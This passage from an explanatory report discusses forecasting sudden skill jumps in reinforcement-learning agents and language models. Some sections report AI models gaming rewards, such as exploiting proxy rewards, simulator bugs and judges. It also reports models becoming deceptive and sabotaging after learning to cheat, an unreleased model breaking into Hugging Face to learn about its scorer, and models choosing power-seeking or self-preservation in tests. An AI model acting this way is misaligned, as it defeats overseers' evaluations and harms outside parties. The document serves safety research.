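m also varies between skills. An agent gains little from a game that calls for ramps if it almost never uses one successfully, so a strategy with many steps, such as box surfing, may take many more encounters to learn than a simple strategy. Predictions for hard skills will therefore be too early if they use an m estimated from easy ones.

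### Thresholds in depth

In some experiments, even the overall score jumps as networks get larger. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks with 4 to 64 layers and in one case up to 1,024. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains one network to distinguish states the agent later reaches from states in other episodes. A second network learns to choose actions that lead toward the goal.

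The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

The improvement often came at one particular depth, which varied by task. It was 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. With 4 layers it fell or threw itself toward the goal, and with 16 it walked. In the U-shaped maze, it still struggled at the wall with 64 layers but learned to vault over it with 256. Someone who had trained humanoids with only 4 and 8 layers would have had little reason to predict that deeper networks would learn to walk or vault.

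Part of the sharpness may come from the measurements. The robot scores nothing until it is close to the goal, and each depth in the main experiment is double the last, so a rise that looks like a step could be spread over many untested depths. The change from falling to walking is harder to explain in this way.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause. They let one network collect all the experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps an agent both find useful experience and learn from it, and each ability makes the other more valuable. This feedback could well produce a threshold, since a slightly better agent collects better data, which improves it further.

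The thresholds depend as much on the method as on the task. Extra depth either didn't help or hurt performance with SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that estimate future reward. It also mostly didn't help contrastive learning when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded experience. As with the small-batch runs in hide-and-seek, training budgets were limited, so the results don't show whether a humanoid with a 4-layer network would eventually walk.

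### Planning the small runs

None of these studies predicted when a large game-playing agent would acquire a particular skill from when small ones did. The procedure below adapts their methods to do this, so it needs testing more than most.

1. **Spread the budgets widely.** Zheng and colleagues' spacing is a sensible model: 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 units of compute for the fit, 1,000 for the test and 10,000 for the final run. At each of the smaller budgets, train several network sizes, because the best size changes with the budget. Five sizes with three seeds each would cost about 22 percent of the final run, and three test runs another 30 percent. Tune the learning rate and batch size at small budgets and extrapolate them as well, or the large run may disappoint for reasons unrelated to its size.

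2. **Fit the onset itself.** Record it in every run. Suppose the median onset is 80 million games for a network with 1 million parameters, 60 million for one with 2 million and 45 million for one with 4 million. Each doubling cuts the number of games by a quarter, so a network with 8 million parameters should take about 34 million games and one with 16 million about 25 million. The compute needed still rises by half with each doubling, because every game costs twice as much. Fit overall strength separately, using Elo or another rating instead of reward.

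3. **Hold out the largest size.** Write down the forecast for the network with 8 million parameters, including a range and a probability of failure, before training it. Adding its result to the fit first would turn the test into a description. If the onset falls outside the range, the forecast for 16 million parameters needs a much wider one. Even after a success, the range should widen with distance. In StarPilot, Zheng and colleagues' error doubled from 41 to 80 Elo between ten and a hundred times the compute.

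4. **Look below the average.** Plot the success rate of each known skill at each size, and count how often the agents meet the situations that call for it. A skill that declines as another rises, or a small network that overtakes a larger one, is a reason to distrust the fit near that point.

If no small run shows the skill, there are no onsets to fit, and the forecaster can only say that the skill takes more than the sizes and budgets tried so far. An extrapolation is also of little use if the large run will use a different algorithm, game version or source of data, or if the skill is a response to an opponent's strategy that the small runs never reached. Extrapolating to ten times the largest tested run is already ambitious. In reinforcement learning on language models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found extrapolations highly reliable only up to about twice the compute in mathematics,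 and less reliable in coding and planning.

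## Applying the method to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in the earlier sections started from random parameters, so at first they almost never succeeded at anything difficult. Language models, the agents that matter most now, start from a base model already trained on a vast amount of text. During reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a problem. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and receives a reward if the answer passes an automatic check.

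This head start can remove most of a plateau. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that during training, the success rate of DeepSeek-AI's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. By the two-action formula, an agent that started at 0.1 percent would take about 70 times as long to reach 15.6 percent as to go from there to 77.9 percent.

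An average success rate can hide problems that the model almost never solves at the start of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested a base model with 14 billion parameters on a puzzle called BoxNet. The model succeeded on 3.8 percent of single attempts, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved only 34 percent of the problems at least once. Its success rate on each of the others was probably below 0.3 percent.

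### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 gradient steps using 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million episodes. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the required format. It received no reward for checking its work, but its answers grew longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" in these passages suddenly increased. DeepSeek-AI calls this an "aha moment", a phrase the model produced when it stopped partway through some algebra to re-evaluate it.

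Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined whether this behaviour was new. They gave 500 mathematics problems to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek-AI had trained R1-Zero. They counted self-reflections by combining a keyword search with classification by another language model. Nearly all the base models already produced self-reflections. One response from DeepSeek-V3-Base includes the lines "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

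So reinforcement learning didn't create self-reflection from nothing in this model. But Liu and colleagues' evidence is about the model before reinforcement learning, so training could still have made self-reflection much more common within a short time, as in the two-action example. They also found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model.

It is less clear how much the rise helped. Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The word "wait" is also a loose measure of self-correction, because a model can write it without correcting anything, and longer answers leave more room for it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses a finer measure, in which a language model labels four behaviours separately. One is backtracking, where the model being tested identifies an error and changes its method. These labels still don't show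 whether the change helped. Forecasting self-correction as a skill would require counting how often the model goes wrong at first but still reaches the right answer.

The growing length of the answers has a similar problem. DeepSeek-AI attributes it to the model learning to use more thinking time, but Liu and colleagues show that the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may have contributed. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each answer's influence by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second one, wrong answers stopped getting longer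 and longer.

R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length also jumped after 8,200 steps, because DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. As in Dota 2, someone who saw only the curve might mistake the developers' change for a new skill, so forecasters should mark every change of settings on the plot.

### New strategies or more frequent old ones

The dispute over the aha moment is part of a larger one about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Sceptics such as Yue and others (2025) argue that this training mostly makes models more likely to use strategies they already have. Their main evidence is that base models catch up with or overtake the trained models when both get many attempts at each problem.

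*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that, after training on mathematics, the Qwen model usually did better with one attempt per problem but solved fewer mathematics problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, the same training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

The study also compared the strategies used by the base and trained models, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

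Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that none of the 16 answers will contain it, and at 1 percent the chance is 85 percent. Some of the 12.7 percent probably consists of strategies that the base model used rarely and that became common with training. In the study's mathematical model, a trained model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts without gaining any new strategy.

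This uncertainty matters less for forecasting than for the philosophical question of what counts as new. By sampling a few thousand answers before training, a forecaster can find a strategy that the base model uses in only one answer out of a thousand. If that strategy leads to correct answers more often than other strategies do, it is a good candidate for a later jump. Forecasters could not have found box surfing this way, because the hide-and-seek agents started from random behaviour.

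### Predicting the second half of a run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to forecast the average success rate late in a run from the earlier part of the same run. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. To these results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

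$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute used so far, in graphics processor hours (GPU-hours), and R is the average success rate. R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its total gain, and a larger B makes the rise steeper.

The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to only the first 50,000 GPU-hours of results predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the run levelled off near 65 percent. Refitting the curve to the whole run gives a ceiling of 65.5 percent.

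The forecast was accurate, but it was also easier than it sounds. From the published parameters, one can calculate how much of the total gain each model had already made when the fitting stopped:

| Run | Data used for the fit (GPU-hours) | Run continued to | Share of total gain at end of fit | Share at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | Up to 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
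| 8 billion parameters, large batches | Up to 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | Up to 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In the largest run, a forecast of no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been wrong by at most three percentage points. Khatri and colleagues give a margin of error of two points, but this describes how much the fitted ceiling varied across three runs with the same settings, not the error of their forecasts. A harder test would stop the fit near C_mid, which was about 10,900 GPU-hours in the largest run, when half of the gain was still to come.

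The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same data from the largest run predicted a ceiling of 100 percent, but 74 percent when the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5 percent in both cases.

Even so, the better curve may be hard to identify in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to results from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. After step 200, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A careful forecaster would report both predictions and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

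Forecasts like these also assume that training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues found that a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, seemingly because the length limit cut off some answers. When 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off, performance typically got worse and did not recover without intervention. The share of cut-off answers is therefore a useful warning sign, and it is easy to record.

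Early results can also make the wrong settings look best. Small batches did better at first, but larger ones eventually overtook them. The fitted ceiling was 61 percent with batches of 768 answers and 64.5 percent with the large batches of the longest run. McCandlish and colleagues' formula doesn't account for batch size changing the best level a run can reach.

The fit leaves out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when success rises quickly and less regularly. Like the Elo curves for games, it also describes an average over many problems, so individual skills could appear suddenly without noticeably affecting the fit.

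### From no solutions to nearly all of them

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for such skills on purpose. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families by the methods needed to solve them. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories, so a language model could not have seen solutions in it before.

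In the family they studied most closely, the factory has to accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. The model, which had 4 billion parameters, failed all 128 attempts at every test problem. Sun and colleagues then trained it in three ways:

- **Reward only for a complete solution.** The success rate stayed at zero because no attempt ever earned a reward.
- **Partial credit for each test case that the program handled correctly.** The partial score improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Complete solutions remained below 0.01 percent.
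- **Partial credit first, then reward only for complete solutions.** After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

Although Sun and colleagues call this grokking, the plateau looks more like a wait for rare successes, which reinforcement then makes more frequent. The model was still failing on its training problems before the jump, whereas the networks in the clock-arithmetic experiments had already learned their training examples.

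Two further experiments, which both increased the number of useful examples, support this explanation. When the researchers reused successful answers in later training, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which test cases its program had failed also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable.

A forecaster might have been able to predict the jump from the training logs. Each step used 768 attempts. Suppose the success rate was 0.01 percent at the switch and then followed the two-action formula, reaching 1 percent at step 450. The first 50 steps would contain about four complete solutions, and the 50 steps around step 350 would contain about 17. At step 350, the formula would predict a success rate of 50 percent about 105 steps later, even though the curve would still look flat on an ordinary plot.

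If the model instead discovered the key idea in one lucky attempt, the number of complete solutions would show no trend before the jump. Plotting that number on a logarithmic axis would help distinguish the two cases. The speed of the jump would also help, because in this example the formula predicts a climb from 1 to 90 percent in about six steps.

GRPO divides an answer's influence by its length and by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With one success among 16 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it makes the update about four times as large. With eight successes, the update only doubles. Rare successes therefore count for more than in the two-action formula, which shortens the plateau somewhat.

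### When partial credit is a false alarm

Partial credit did not work for every family. In a harder one, the partial score also rose and then levelled off, but the model never produced a complete solution. A forecaster who watched only the partial score could not have known which family would end in a jump. Complete solutions are a better sign, because even a handful of them after the warm-up gives strict training something to reinforce.

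Practice on easier families also had mixed results. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic problems and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to solve nearly all the target problems after it practised recognising patterns in the tape, but its success rate stayed low after it practised treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers. The target problems also involve finding patterns, so the first kind of practice taught a prerequisite. A forecaster who knew only the difficulty of the intermediate families would have expected the same result from both.

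In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate was close to zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70 percent. Afterwards, it could also solve 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined several elements in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, although it had practised each element only separately. It remained near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding conditions under which a ball repeats its path perfectly. When skills combine like parts of a program, a model may therefore be able to combine them as soon as it learns the last one, while other skills need separate forecasts.

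### Fitting the smooth curve and the jumps together

The results of Khatri and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are compatible. Suppose the factory puzzles made up 2 percent of a large mixed test. If the model went from solving none of them to solving all of them, its average score would rise by two points. That is within the margin Khatri and colleagues give for their ceiling, so the jump would be easy to overlook.

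The jump would probably also come later in a mixed training set. If the puzzles made up 2 percent of the training problems and the other problems didn't help, the model would need 22,500 steps to get as much practice as it got in the experiment's 450-step plateau. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training took less than half that many steps. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the hardest problems separately instead of averaging them with easier ones.

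The training recipe can shift these proportions during a run. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed each problem once the model solved it at least 90 percent of the time. Under this rule, an improving model trains more on the problems it still fails, so a jump on a hard family could come sooner than that family's original share of the training set suggests.

A forecaster can sort the problems before training by sampling the base model. Liu and colleagues give each model eight attempts per problem. That is enough to show that training can start on some problems, but a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 92 percent of the time. Pooling similar problems works better, because 128 attempts at each of 100 problems would produce about 13 successes even at a success rate of 0.1 percent.

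An S-shaped curve is a reasonable forecast for types of problem that the model already solves fairly often. If the model succeeds only rarely, the forecaster should track the number of successes from step to step and expect a plateau. If it never succeeds in many thousands of attempts, the forecaster should give a high probability to no onset, unless the developer plans to add partial credit or suitable easier problems.

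Forecasts for skills outside the training set are much less reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same mathematics problems had their scores move in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems also changed whether the Qwen model scored above or below its base model on one programming test with many attempts per problem. Anyone who wants to predict how training will affect a side skill should therefore test it in a small run with the same base model and the same mixture of problems.

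### When the new skill is cheating

Reward hacking, or cheating for reward, can also begin partway through training, and developers sometimes plan around this. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks as judges when it trained R1-Zero on reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, it used reward models to judge general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on such rewards may lead to reward hacking. This amounts to using earlier experience to roughly forecast when reward hacking would begin and decide when to stop training.

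In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tracked a model's other behavior as it learned to cheat. The researchers first gave the model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. When cheating became common, the model's results on tests for deception and sabotage got sharply worse, although the training rewarded neither.

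A forecast of the cheating alone would have missed the wider, more worrying changes. These came at about the same time as the cheating, so neither gave much warning of the other. A developer should therefore run broad tests of behavior on every checkpoint around the expected onset, including tests that seem unrelated to the task.

The point at which cheating began in Anthropic's experiment can't be used to predict when it would begin in ordinary training, because the documents had told the model how to cheat. When the instructions described the shortcuts as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but this led to much less misconduct elsewhere.

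To measure the onset, the developer needs a check that the model cannot influence and that is not part of the reward, because a jump in cheating and a jump in real skill can produce the same reward curve. If the reward rises while the result of this check stays flat or falls, the model may be cheating. People should also read a small sample of the highest-scoring answers, since the check may have weaknesses too.

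### Jumps between successive models

News about AI often mixes jumps within a training run with jumps from one model to the next. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 to 16 points a year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose far more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 0.5 percent for the best model in March 2026 and 62.7 percent in September on its standard setup.

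The index averages many tests, so it can stay smooth while the score on one of them jumps. But these figures don't show when during training any model acquired its skill. The March score is from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the September score is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two separately trained models that may differ in size, data, algorithm and training compute. The two published scores would be the same whether GPT-6 Astra learned to solve such puzzles gradually over its whole training or within a few hundred steps.

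Testing saved checkpoints of a single model on the same puzzles with the same setup would show whether the skill appeared suddenly in that training run. OpenAI could do this for GPT-6 Astra if it kept the checkpoints. If the skill did appear suddenly, the developers could search the earlier checkpoints for signs of the coming jump and test those signs in the next run.

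## Allowing for strategies nobody has named

Every method so far starts from a named skill, so none of them covers a surprise such as box surfing. A forecaster can still estimate how likely an unlisted strategy is to appear, and can test often enough to notice it soon after it does.

### When larger agents find a loophole

Many unlisted strategies exploit a reward that doesn't quite match what the designer wants. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when this happens in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: driving automated cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and trained agents on proxy rewards that differ from it. Of the nine proxies they tried,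 some gave the goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one, in the driving task, covered only part of the road.

They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five (three in traffic and one in the COVID task), the true reward dropped suddenly at a critical network size.

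In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Agents with networks below the threshold size let their cars merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway go faster, but the people in the stopped cars never finish their commutes.

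These thresholds concern network size, so they don't show when an agent switches during training. The one experiment on training time used Riverraid, with a proxy reward that penalised jerky flying too lightly. The true reward rose along with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued.

An obvious safety check, measuring how closely the proxy and true reward agree, would not have helped much. Pan and colleagues measured this from game to game, both early in training and at the end, and the correlation was clearly positive in most cases, even for agents that exploited the proxy. Some Riverraid agents, which were rewarded for surviving without shooting, also exploited a simulator bug that let them halt the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on.

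Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could flag the bad agents without seeing the true reward or knowing the exploit. The program gets one trusted agent, which people have checked. It measures how differently the unknown agent and the trusted one would act in the same situations. The table shows how often each detector ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. (Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.)

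| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, part of the road | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and nobody can know beforehand which one will work best on an unknown exploit. The test was also easier than real use, since 38 of the 74 agents were problematic and the researchers left out ambiguous ones. More importantly for a forecaster, the detectors only recognise an agent that has already switched strategies, so they can help people notice a switch sooner but can't predict when it will happen. They may also flag a harmless new strategy, because it too differs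 from what the trusted agent would do.

Since 2022, work on language models has shown similar changes within a single run, such as the broader misbehaviour that appeared in Anthropic's experiment once cheating became common. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hacking was a named skill for which OpenAI had a threshold, but a test of that skill may not reveal that a model will attack an outside company to learn about its own test.

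### What past surprises say about the next one

Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 recorded games from one checkpoint by strategy and find twelve strategies, four of which occur in only one game each. They can estimate the chance that the next game will show a new strategy by dividing the number of strategies seen exactly once by the number of games, which gives 4/1,000, or 0.4 percent. The statistician I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance can only fall as the reviewers watch more games from the same checkpoint, so another 1,000 games should show at most about four new strategies.

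This is useful because it quantifies what the reviewers have missed. But it describes a fixed policy, and training changes the policy. A trick that the agent performs in one game out of a million will almost certainly be missing from the sample, but training can make it the agent's main strategy if it earns a high reward.

A more basic problem with counting how often new strategies have appeared during training is that the count can miss differences in what the simulator allows. Two hide-and-seek arenas might differ in a single line of code that lets a seeker move a box while standing on it in the first arena but not in the second. Until a seeker first tries this, the games in the two arenas look the same. Any formula based only on past strategies therefore gives both arenas the same odds of a new strategy, although box surfing is impossible in the second. A forecaster should therefore examine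 the simulator as well.

Two teams can estimate how many loopholes remain undiscovered by searching the simulator independently and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds ten, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the loopholes, there are 8/0.4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about six. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low, because a loophole that one team overlooks tends to be hard for the other team to find too.

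### Forecasting from the tail of many samples

A forecaster can do better when the unwanted behaviour is rare but recognisable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones (not the Jones of the Hex study), Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a small test what a language model would do after far more requests. Because a model's answers vary, a request that it refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, and the risk comes mostly from the few requests where it is highest.

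The method works as follows. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test, keep the ten highest, and convert each to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a larger set of requests than anybody has tested. Along the line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor.

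For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Among 10,000 requests, the exponent should be 2.67, a probability of 0.2 percent. Among 100,000 it should be 1.78, or 1.7 percent, and among a million 1.19, or 6.5 percent. The danger can be predicted from how the highest probabilities grew in the small test, even though no request in that test looked dangerous.

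Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

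They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere under many different standing instructions. Predictions of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where the model had not preferred the bad answer under any instruction in the small test, the error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

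All of these forecasts apply only to a finished model that receives the same kind of requests as in the test, and at most a thousand times as many. They no longer apply if the model is trained further or attackers change their approach. Fitting only ten values also makes the forecasts sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

The method needs a behaviour that somebody can recognise, but this can be an outcome instead of a strategy. In hide-and-seek, the forecaster could have counted how often a seeker got inside a closed fort while all the ramps were locked. That count would include box surfing even if nobody had imagined it. At each checkpoint, the forecaster could estimate the chance of this outcome from many starting positions and extrapolate to the millions of positions the agents will meet before the next test. This goes beyond what Jones and colleagues tried, but it could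 show when lucky successes will become common enough for training to reinforce.

### How far apart to test

The two-action curve, which gives the success rate of an agent that learns from its own rare successes, shows how much a skill can improve between tests. Suppose the success rate starts at 1 percent and reaches 90 percent after time T. At a quarter of T, it is only 1.4 percent. A developer who next tests at T, after four times as much training, would find a success rate of 90 percent. If the earlier test consists of 100 attempts, there is a 24 percent chance that all of them fail.

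Spacing the tests more closely helps because the last test before the jump then comes later on the curve. The table assumes the worst timing, in which one test falls exactly at T.

| Training at each test, relative to the last | Success rate at the last test before T | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Total attempts over a thousandfold increase in training |
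|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4% | 24% | 210 | 1,050 |
| 2 times | 2.4% | 9% | 122 | 1,220 |
| 1.5 times | 4.5% | 1% | 65 | 1,110 |
| 1.33 times | 7.6% | 0.04% | 38 | 910 |

The last column shows that testing more often takes about the same total number of attempts, because each test needs fewer. If tests are easy to set up, there is little reason to wait for a fourfold increase.

A simple formula covers other starting rates. While the success rate p is small, the remaining wait is proportional to 1/p. If each test comes after r times as much training as the last, the unlucky test falls at 1/r of the wait, when the success rate has grown from its starting value p₀ to about p₀·r/(r−1). By the rule that a 95 percent chance of seeing one success takes about three divided by the success rate, the number of attempts is

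$$N\approx\frac{3(r-1)}{r\,p_0}$$

For a skill that starts at 0.1 percent and is tested at every doubling, the formula gives 1,500 attempts. This is slightly more than needed, because the true rate is a little higher than the approximation. The same numbers apply to a strategy that has no name, except that an attempt is then a recorded game that a reviewer watches. If a strategy occurs in 1.4 percent of games, a reviewer who would recognise it as new has a 95 percent chance of finding it in 210 recordings.

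One success proves only that the agent can succeed. Measuring whether its success rate is rising takes many more attempts. Each test needs about 5,400 attempts to distinguish a rate of 1.4 percent from 1 percent by two standard errors.

Spacing tests by multiples also assumes that agents start learning every skill at the beginning of training, which wasn't true in hide-and-seek. With tests at 25, 100 and 400 million games, the researchers would have found forts at the first test and ramps at the second. At the third they would have found two new strategies at once, since ramp defence appeared at 110 million games and box surfing at 380 million. Tests every 100 million games or so would have been enough to catch ramp defence before box surfing appeared. The forecaster should therefore return to closely spaced tests whenever a new strategy appears.

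### What the developers' own rules assume

Some AI companies have published rules for retesting models as they improve. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute.) Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level, so that the model could not reach that level before the next test, at most a fourfold increase later.

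The buffer fails on a curve like the two-action one, where the skill starts at 1 percent. With a fixed network and batch size, the alarm would have to go off at 1.25 percent to leave a factor of six in compute before the skill reaches 90 percent. An alarm set at 10 percent leaves a factor of only 1.28, and one set at 50 percent leaves 1.12. The buffer works if ability rises gently with compute, or if the test tasks are much easier than the dangerous ones.

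In an October 2024 entry in its update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that current techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities improve more smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions may become necessary. The same update extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

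Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month limits between rounds of testing. It also called for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round, and let the officer in charge set a limit lower than fourfold if a model was only just below a threshold. The lower limit is sensible because a fixed multiple is most dangerous when a model is close to a threshold.

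Anthropic planned to measure effective compute, which triggers the detailed tests, by performance on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science. A jump in one rare skill barely changes such an average, so it may not trigger the tests that should catch it.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use falls within the policy's scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same interval. These deadlines are for publishing analyses of models already in use, and they aren't tied to a compute multiple. Anthropic decides for itself how often to test a model in training. A calendar interval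 suits gradual change, but the hide-and-seek experiment went through all six stages in less than five days.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement, explains that a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The announcement also introduces tests that OpenAI can run more often, because models now improve more frequently and sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on training compute could miss those improvements. But the new tests still depend on somebody having named the right areas. OpenAI's 2023 framework did include a process for identifying unknown risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

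In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the possible cyber capabilities of its Astra model as reasons for stronger monitoring at all stages of training. The Next Web reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute and is mandatory for the most capable training runs. Constant monitoring removes the gap between tests, so it doesn't rely on skill improving smoothly, but it still relies on the monitor to recognise the new behaviour.

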